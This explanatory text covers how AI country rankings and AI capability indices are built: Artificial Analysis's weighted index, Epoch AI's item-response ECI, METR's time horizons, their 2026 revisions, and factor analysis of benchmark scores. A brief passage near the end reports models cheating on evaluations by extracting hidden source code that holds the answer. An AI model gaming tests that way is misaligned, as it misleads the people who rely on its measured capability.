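Country rankings of AI disagree partly because some use totals and others use amounts per head. Say Hi Korean (2026) reports Stanford HAI's figures for AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024: 14.31 in South Korea, 12.25 in Luxembourg, 6.95 in China and 4.68 in the United States. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so its figure represents roughly 80 patents, while China's represents nearly 100,000. Ten more patents would raise Luxembourg's figure by about 1.5 but barely change China's.

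Totals are suited to measuring a country's power, because a country needs a large amount of computing to train the most capable models, whatever its population. Amounts per head, or per dollar of national income, are suited to measuring how intensively a country uses its resources or how widely its people benefit. Tortoise Media's index includes both kinds, which SecurityInformed (2024) describes as measures of scale and intensity. A total score that combines them does not measure either exactly.

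The invented example has the same fault, because it combines total investment with papers per million people. Suppose A has 300 million people, B has 50 million, C has 10 million and D has 20 million. The complete figures are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total investment ($bn) | 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Total papers | 15,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Investment per head ($) | 333 | 200 | 500 | 50 |
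| Papers per million people | 50 | 100 | 150 | 0 |

Country A leads on both indicators when they are measured as totals, and country C leads on both when they are measured per head, so in either case the weights don't affect which country comes first. A and C were in contention for first place only because the builder had not decided whether the index should measure size or intensity.

### Recomputing the ranks

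If the purpose of an index allows several methods, its builder can compute the ranking under each one (uncertainty analysis). The builder can then identify which choices cause most of the differences between the rankings (sensitivity analysis).

In the original example, suppose the builder considers it reasonable to use logs or not, to take an arithmetic or a geometric mean, and to weight investment at 40%, 50% or 60%. With min-max scaling, this makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of the index. A comes first in seven and C in five, while D is always last. A and C each range from first place to third, so the data do not support a firm claim about which of them leads.

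The weight on investment has the most effect on which country comes first. A leads in one of the four versions with a weight of 40%, two of the four with 50%, and all four with 60%. Logs also matter, since A leads in five of the six versions without them and two of the six with them. The type of mean matters least, with A leading in three of the six arithmetic versions and four of the six geometric ones. The builder should therefore spend more time justifying the weight and the use of logs than the mean.

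With many countries, the builder can summarise the movement as the average shift in rank:

average shift = (1/M) × Σ |rank in the reference version − rank in the new version|,

where M is the number of countries and the sum runs over all of them. If the reference order is A, C, B, D and the new order is C, A, B, D, two of the four countries move by one place, and the average shift is 0.5. An average can hide a large move by one country, so users also need each country's range of ranks.

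A's share of wins depends on which choices the builder tried, so seven wins out of twelve doesn't mean there is a 58% chance that A is ahead. If the builder had also tried a weight of 70%, A would have won more often. The builder should settle the list of reasonable choices before seeing the ranks, which also gives some protection against the kind of political pressure that surrounded the World Bank's abandoned *Doing Business* ranking. The test covers only the choices on the list, so an index of telephone lines and postal reliability might have very stable ranks and still be a poor measure of AI strength.

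### An index or a dashboard

The alternative to a single index is a dashboard, which shows the indicators side by side without combining them. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators. "Aggregators" believe that a summary can capture something real and that it gets the attention of the media and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider any weights arbitrary.

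The best argument for aggregation is that readers can still examine the component scores of a good index. The Philippines scored 57.76 out of 100 in Oxford Insights' index, above the regional average of 49.11, but Cruz reports that it scored low on AI infrastructure and resilience. The total prompted the newspaper to cover the subject, and the government could see from the pillar scores which areas to examine. This works only if the index's builder publishes the component scores and readers look beyond the total.

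A dashboard is better when the indicators point in different directions and the user can act on each of them separately. Digital Today (2026), summarising the AI Index, reports that the United States leads in capital, infrastructure and AI chips, and China in patents, papers and autonomous robots. An official planning export controls on chips needs the results for capital, infrastructure and chips, while one planning research partnerships needs those for patents, papers and robots. A single combined score for each country would be less useful to both officials.

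Some index builders publish total scores but try to avoid ranking countries. *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* presents an index from WITSA, an international alliance of technology industry associations. The index follows the handbook and deliberately includes no overall ranking, but it combines each economy's seven pillar scores into one score from 0 to 100, so readers can easily produce a ranking themselves. The OECD also says that its index is not intended as a country ranking, but readers can use its scores to rank countries too.

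Readers of separate pillar scores still need to know how each pillar was scaled. WITSA (2026) reports that economies average 30.6 on entrepreneurship and 62.8 on data, and calls entrepreneurship the scarcest capability. In the invented example, the same investment figures average 0.28 with min-max scaling and 0.46 if the builder takes logs first. A low average may reflect a few very high values that stretch the scale, so comparing averages between pillars requires a reason to believe that 50 means the same on each. A dashboard that shows dollars and patents in their original units avoids this problem.

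Some decisions do need a single ranking. A development bank that can afford to help ten countries prepare for AI can't choose them from a dashboard alone unless its staff weigh the indicators in their heads. An index makes those weights public. The bank could recompute the ranking under every method it considers reasonable and fund the countries that are always among the ten least prepared. For countries that are among the ten under only some methods, it would do better to look at each country's needs than to rely on a half-point difference in scores.

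## Putting benchmark scores on one capability scale

The benchmarks in an index of AI models stop being useful much sooner than the indicators in a country ranking, which can stay in use for decades. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, leaving later models only eight points to gain. It scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a hard school competition, so that test could not separate it from weaker models. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's most difficult tier.

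No single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, so a long series has to combine several. Artificial Analysis averages a set of current tests and replaces them as they saturate. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and places old and new ones on a common scale. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it.

### A weighted average of current tests

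Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, in use since November 2026. The index has four categories, each weighted at 25%.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office tasks from long projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business applications | 5% |
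| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10%) without making things up (5%) | 15% |
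| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 difficult questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

The index is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight, so ten more points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to the total. Most of the evaluations produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase partly depends on AI judges that compare two models' work and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on wins and losses against rated opponents. It then converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1:

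score = (Elo − 500) / 2000.

GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, which converts to a score of 0.25 and adds 3.75 points to the model's index score. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, GPT-5.5 would get 7.5 points, and every gap between two models' ratings would count twice as much.

Percentage scores also depend on the scoring rule. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but no credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's safety rules. When Artificial Analysis added this test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the tasks.

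Replacing a test changes every model's total. If a test has a weight of 10% and a model scores 90% on the old version but 60% on its harder replacement, the model's index falls by 3 points. Artificial Analysis made several such replacements within weeks in September 2026. The earlier scores below are from August for Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and from July for the other two models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

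| Model | July or August 2026 | Late September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |

The leading score published by Artificial Analysis was 63 in August, 53 in September and 65 in November, the last from Claude Fable 5.2. The September drop comes entirely from the new tests. The models that scored 53, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were two points ahead of Opus 5 on the same version of the index.

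Price statisticians have a similar problem when shops stop selling a product, and they link the old and new series through a period that has both. That works less well here, because the models did not all fall by the same amount. If Opus 5 is the link, Fable 5.1's score of 53 corresponds to 53 + 12 = 65 on the old version, two points above Opus 5. If Fable 5 is the link, it corresponds to 63, which is no improvement on Opus 5 at all. (Fable 5's old score also predates a change of graders in August, but that moved most models by less than a point.)

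Artificial Analysis avoids the need for a link by republishing its results under the new version, so scores on its current leaderboard are comparable with one another. Scores copied from news reports or old screenshots may come from an earlier version and not be comparable. Raschka, who includes the index in an online gallery of models, records the date of each data pull and checks the index version before updating a score.

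### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI keeps old benchmarks in its data and estimates their difficulty. The method is item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho and colleagues applied it to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

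C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D).

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Each extra point of capability raises this logarithm by α, whether the model starts at 20% or 90% accuracy.

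Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

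The last row follows from the rearranged formula. At 80% the ratio of right to wrong is 4, and ln 4 is 1.386. At 20% the ratio is 1/4, and its logarithm is −1.386. Going from 20% to 80% therefore raises the left side by 2.77, which requires 2.77/0.08 = 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 2.77/0.21 = 13 points on ARC-AGI.

A steep benchmark distinguishes well between models near its own difficulty but saturates sooner. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. With the slopes above, the formula predicts scores of 98.7% and 98.0% on ARC-AGI, a gap that a few unlucky answers could reverse. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, it predicts 83.9% and 81.6%, which still separates the models a little.

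### Estimating everything at once

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the scores, which lets it compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model P scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. By the same arithmetic as before, P is 1.386/0.1 = 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 27.7 points apart. Model Q took only the hard benchmark and model R took only the easy one. Both scored 50%, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. Q is therefore 27.7 points more capable than R, even though they got the same score and have no benchmark in common.

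Real data contain many such gaps. In Epoch AI's published results for its three example benchmarks, no model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. OTIS Mock AIME connects them, because GPT-4 and a few other models have scores on both it and GSM8K, and GPT-5 and its contemporaries have scores on both it and FrontierMath. At one stage the full data set had 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 5,733 possible model-benchmark pairs.

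The comparison depends on the accuracy of the connecting results. If P had scored 85% on the easy benchmark by luck, the estimated distance between the two benchmarks would be 31.2 points instead of 27.7. Q would then gain 3.5 points relative to R, even though neither model's answers had changed. With many connecting models, such errors partly cancel out.

The benchmark scores also don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Doubling every C and D while halving every α, for example, changes the unit but not the predictions. Epoch AI therefore had to fix two scores on the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, which it may revisit as it adds models and benchmarks.

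### The Bayesian version and its intervals

In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the ECI to a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, they did this to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to be able to compare models directly.

The new method produces thousands of sets of plausible values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with values that fit the benchmark scores well appearing more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, one can count the sets in which the first is ahead. If it is ahead in 3,400 of 4,000, the probability that it is more capable is 85%, given the method's assumptions. Comparing the two models' intervals would not give this probability, because the errors in their ECIs may be related.

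Epoch AI allows some benchmarks to have noisier scores than others, and assumes that the noise shrinks as the predicted score approaches 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points when the predicted score is 50%, they typically miss by 6 points when it is 90%. Only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90% get an ECI, because scores near 0% or 100% are consistent with a wide range of capabilities.

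The two fixed models have no uncertainty on the published scale by definition, but uncertainty in their raw values carries over to other models' scores. Suppose one plausible set of raw values, before conversion to the published scale, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1, GPT-5 at 3 and a new model at 4.5. The 20 ECI points between the fixed models then equal 2 raw units, and the new model gets 130 + 20 × 3.5/2 = 165. If another set differs only in putting GPT-5 at 3.2, the new model gets 130 + 20 × 3.5/2.2 = 161.8. The intervals don't include any doubt about whether one number per model is enough.

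### Anthropic's version

The AECI, which Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's index, covers about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary, traces the AECI's first public use to Anthropic's risk evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The internal tests let Anthropic place its models using evidence nobody else has, and rival developers can't tune their models for unseen tests, but outsiders can't inspect the tests.

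Similar scores on the AECI and the ECI are not evidence that two models are equally capable. Both scales give recent models scores in the 160s, such as an AECI of 161.98 for Mythos 5.1 and an ECI of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the position of Anthropic's internal benchmarks relative to the public ones depends on a small number of connecting scores, like those of model P above. The scales also use different mixes of benchmarks. If Anthropic's tests contain more coding, a model that improves mainly at coding will gain more on the AECI than on the ECI. To convert between the scales, somebody would need both scores for many models and would have to check how closely the scores follow a line.

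### METR's time horizon

METR's scale uses a unit that people already understand, human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it should complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. It isn't how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

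METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on tasks from those fields. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours has a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time people took when checking the task. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

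probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. This is the ECI formula with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. Because METR takes difficulty from human times, it can fit each model without using other models' results. METR also fits a slope for each model, whereas the ECI has a slope for each benchmark. When the ECI was new, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

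The curve gives a horizon for any success rate. To get the 80% horizon, METR divides the 50% horizon, h, by 4^(1/β), where β is the slope. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be 3 hours. The 80% figure is more relevant for anyone who needs reliable work.

The time a task takes people explains only part of how hard it is for a model, so a 50% success rate at a given task length doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours on this page. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

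### How firm a 12-hour horizon is

In a March review of its own method, METR (2026) tested how much its results depended on choices in the analysis, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. In one test, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its performance, but its horizon fell to 9 hours. A logistic curve fitted to a strong model puts its success rate on very short tasks near 100%, so even a few failures there flatten the whole curve and make it cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and so shortened the horizon.

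Using the same slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's current method does, and would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Excluding the publicly available tasks cuts its horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

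The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks listed as longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of these alternatives stay within the published confidence intervals, but only because those intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

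These problems grow as models become able to complete the suite's longest tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in a February progress report, and has warned on its website since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### The quality of the scores that go in

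Averaging scores or fitting curves to them cannot correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The sample does not match the set of benchmarks in any one index, but index builders choose from the same literature.

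Leaving out the uncertainty matters most for short tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, Astra's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the three attempts at each task are independent, and 6 points if they always have the same result. Astra's 7-point lead on this test alone could be due to chance, although comparing the models task by task would be more precise. Combining many tests reduces the effect of such errors. If this test has a weight of 10% in an index, an error of 6 points moves the index by only 0.6 points.

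The people running a benchmark also make choices that change a model's score.

Many models can spend more or less computing on an answer, and this setting can change their scores. In an early version of the ECI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.07 in its ordinary mode and 142.50 with a large allowance for reasoning. More effort doesn't always help. GPT-5 scored slightly lower at high effort (149.63) than at medium effort (150.00). Cost is another reason to report the setting. At their highest settings, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and Astra cost $3.26.

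A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra got that score with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the neutral one that the benchmark's organisers use. In a weighted average where this test counted for 10%, the choice of harness would change the result by 3.7 points. In the ECI formula, with a slope of 0.21 and no other benchmarks, it would change the result by 30 points. Including other benchmarks would reduce that effect, especially since a score near 100% gives little information about how far above the test a model is. Scaffolds don't always matter this much. When METR changed its evaluation software, it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new systems. The two systems gave time horizons within about a minute of each other for two of the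 models, and three minutes apart for the third.

A model's benchmark score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task, and each attempt is independent. Its average score over single attempts is 60%. If graders count a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, it scores 99%, and if all five have to succeed, it scores 8%. Artificial Analysis generally uses the average over single attempts. The ECI now takes each model's best result across its settings, according to Aigazine. This suits measuring the most a model can do, but the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. If five settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 3 points, the best score will be about 3.5 points above the true value on average. Models tested in more settings therefore have an advantage.

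A developer can run eight benchmarks and publish only the four best scores. An index that can be calculated with missing data will then overestimate the model's capability. Epoch AI uses some scores from developers, especially for older benchmarks, but also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

Models sometimes get the right result by cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contains the answer. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

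### Revisions in 2026

All three public scales changed during 2026, and Artificial Analysis alone released nine versions of its index.

| Month | Scale | Revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Artificial Analysis 4.0 | Three new tests in place of three old ones | Top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below |
| January | Time horizon 1.1 | 228 tasks instead of 170, and new evaluation software | GPT-5 rose by 55%; a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% |
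| Early 2026 | ECI | Best result across settings | One score per model |
| March | Time horizon | Correction of an error in the curve fitting | Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% |
| May | Time horizon | Warning about results above 16 hours | No change to existing scores |
| June | Artificial Analysis 4.1 | One saturated test dropped, three upgraded | Weight of agent tasks rose from 25% to 34% |
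| August | Artificial Analysis 4.1.1 | New AI graders and an updated test | Most models moved by less than a point; one rose by 2.7 |
| September | Artificial Analysis 4.2 and 4.3 | Harder tests, more of them private | Opus 5 fell from 63 to 51 |
| September | Artificial Analysis 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | New judges and a new way to fit Elo ratings | Ratings shifted, mostly without changing the order on AA-Briefcase |
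| October | Artificial Analysis 5.0 | Four tests dropped, three added, two upgraded | Equal weights for the four categories |
| November | Artificial Analysis 5.0.1 | More robust grading of the physics test | New physics scores for all models |
| November | ECI | Bayesian model | New intervals and direct comparisons |
| November | Time horizon | Much longer and more open-ended tasks | Wider range of measurement |

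The January figures for the Artificial Analysis index come from VentureBeat, which describes the fall in scores as a deliberate attempt to restore room for improvement. In June, the company dropped IFBench because it no longer separated the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and in September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, for the same reason (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Over the two September versions, it also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45% to make the index harder to game. By November, none of the tests in the January version remained in its original form.

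Improving a measure can still change estimates of past progress, as METR's January revision of its task suite did. METR (2026) added long tasks, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models, and corrected or removed tasks with errors. Under the old suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon was 138 minutes, 16 times the 8.5 minutes estimated for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Under the new suite, the estimates were 214 and 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 59. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

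The March correction concerned a term in the calculation that favoured flatter curves. This term had raised the strongest models' 50% horizons and lowered the weakest models'. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some that require judgement.

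ECI scores can also move without a formal revision, because each new result enters a calculation that covers all models. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.25 at high effort in the early data. Epoch AI later listed it at 147.06, with a 90% interval of 145.34 to 148.51, which excludes the old score. Anyone who cites an ECI score needs to give its date and setting, and a forecaster who wants a consistent series should download all the scores again on the same day.

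## Testing whether one number is enough

A capability index that combines abilities into one number loses more information the more often models are strong in one ability and weak in another. If models that do well in mathematics nearly always do equally well at coding, one number loses little. Researchers investigate this with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed in the early twentieth century to study mental test results.

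### What factor analysis does

The analyst starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. The analyst then looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce these correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor shows how closely its scores follow that factor.

Suppose a single factor has loadings of 0.9 on a mathematics benchmark, 0.8 on science, 0.8 on coding and 0.7 on office tasks. If the benchmarks have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so mathematics and science should correlate at 0.72, and coding and office tasks at 0.56. If coding and office tasks actually correlate at 0.75, they share something that this factor doesn't capture, and the analyst needs a second one. Squaring a loading gives the proportion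 of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics. The other 19% is noise and anything that only this benchmark measures.

Some researchers use principal component analysis instead, which doesn't separate the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each. Its percentages refer to total variance, while those from factor analysis often refer only to shared (common) variance, and the two kinds aren't comparable.

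A general factor is one on which all the benchmarks load strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. "General factor" can mean a statistical pattern, in which scores on different tests rise and fall together, or a single capacity that causes the pattern. Psychologists have found the pattern in people many times but still disagree about its cause. AI models could show it because they learn from much the same internet text, or because developers try to raise scores on all the well-known benchmarks at once.

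A general factor does not prove general intelligence. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 language models, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, like that of a student who does well on every exam after studying hard for each.

### The case for one number

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on the analysis swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) A coding test therefore agrees with a mathematics test almost as well as with another coding test. This is good convergent evidence for a general capability, but weak discriminant evidence that coding is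 a separate ability. However, some of the correlations come from as few as five models, and with a correlation of 0.68, ranks on one benchmark account for only 46% of the variation in ranks on the other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the ECI's data in which one component explained about half the total variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average. The exact share of variance is uncertain because many scores were missing and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases.

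The analysis also produced a second component, barely larger than expected from random data. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on two tests of visual understanding and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

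Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve them all because customers want them all. The scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

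### How progress makes benchmarks look alike

Benchmarks can also correlate simply because newer models are better at most things. Suppose ten models from 2024 average 40 on both a coding test and a vision test, and ten from 2026 average 70 on both. Within each year, the two scores are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5. Across all twenty models, the difference between the years contributes 15² = 225 to the variance of each test, and differences within a year contribute 25, so the correlation between the tests is 225/250, or 0.9.

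To reduce this effect, researchers predict each score from the model's release date and analyse the remainder. If models released in a given month typically score 60 and one of them scores 66, its adjusted score is +6. Krakauer did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Four models are far too few to establish that the general factor is weakening.

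### Two tests that disagree

The most careful study of this question is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or tasks with several steps and tools. One of these, GDPval, consists of professional tasks. Zhu tested whether the four measure anything that a general index does not.

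Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main tests use those. Zhu fixed four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, before collecting the data. The evidence that the hypotheses came first is weaker than a public registration, because Zhu deposited the plan after collecting the data and the timestamps come from the study's own files.

| Expectation | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
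| The first factor holds over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date accounts for at least 30% of the variation in that factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, to 59.6% | No |
| The economic benchmarks then form a factor of their own | Only one factor passes the test | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | R² of 0.808 against 0.771 | Yes, with linear methods |

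The drop missed the 15-point threshold by 0.1 points, which means little. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with both no drop and a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu acknowledges that the threshold also came from a misreading of an earlier study, but did not change it after seeing the result.

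Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real data with those in random data of the same size, to decide how many factors to keep. Only one factor was larger than its random counterpart. Zhu still extracted three factors as an exploration, and all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. That factor is hard to call economic, though, because AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

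For the prediction test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using the models' average score on those eleven and then using their scores on three factors. Using the factors instead of the average raised R², the proportion of variation explained, from 0.771 to 0.808, which reduced the unexplained variation by 16%. The interval for the improvement excludes zero. The factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks on average, so the additional information is not specific to economic work.

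This result holds for linear methods, which use a weighted sum of the inputs. With two decision-tree methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the single index predicted better on all four economic benchmarks. The tree methods made larger errors than the linear ones with either the index or the factors, and 96 cases is a small sample for such flexible methods. These problems probably explain the reversal, but a claim that several factors predict better should still name the method.

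### Why both results can be right

The two tests have very different thresholds. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variance it explains, in units of one benchmark's variance, so the eigenvalues for twelve benchmarks add up to 12. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total. The second was 0.91, or 8%, which is below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, so even a real dimension of that size would fail the test.

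A factor that explains little of the variation in scores can still be useful for prediction. Suppose general capability accounts for 90% of the variation in scores on a coding benchmark, skill with software tools accounts for 5%, and the rest is noise. A researcher looking for large factors would ignore the tool skill. But someone who already knows a model's general capability could halve the unexplained variation, from 10% to 5%, by also measuring that skill.

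Parallel analysis and the loadings show whether the economic benchmarks form a separate group, while the prediction test shows whether differences between models follow more than one pattern, however the benchmarks are grouped. Zhu's test kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, along with Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to one of them. With three factors, the regression can give these related benchmarks more weight than a plain average does. A stricter test would remove all of them at once.

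### Capability and model size

Like release date, model size can make benchmark scores rise together, because models with more parameters tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

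In an ordinary factor analysis of these data, a dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences the factors, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

The thesis's own results weaken this conclusion. The new model differed from the ordinary one both in including size and in using scores that Kearns had transformed to correct for guessing and to spread out values near the top and bottom of the scale. With the transformation but without size, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as in the new model. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. Kearns's model also predicted unseen tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal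 components, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

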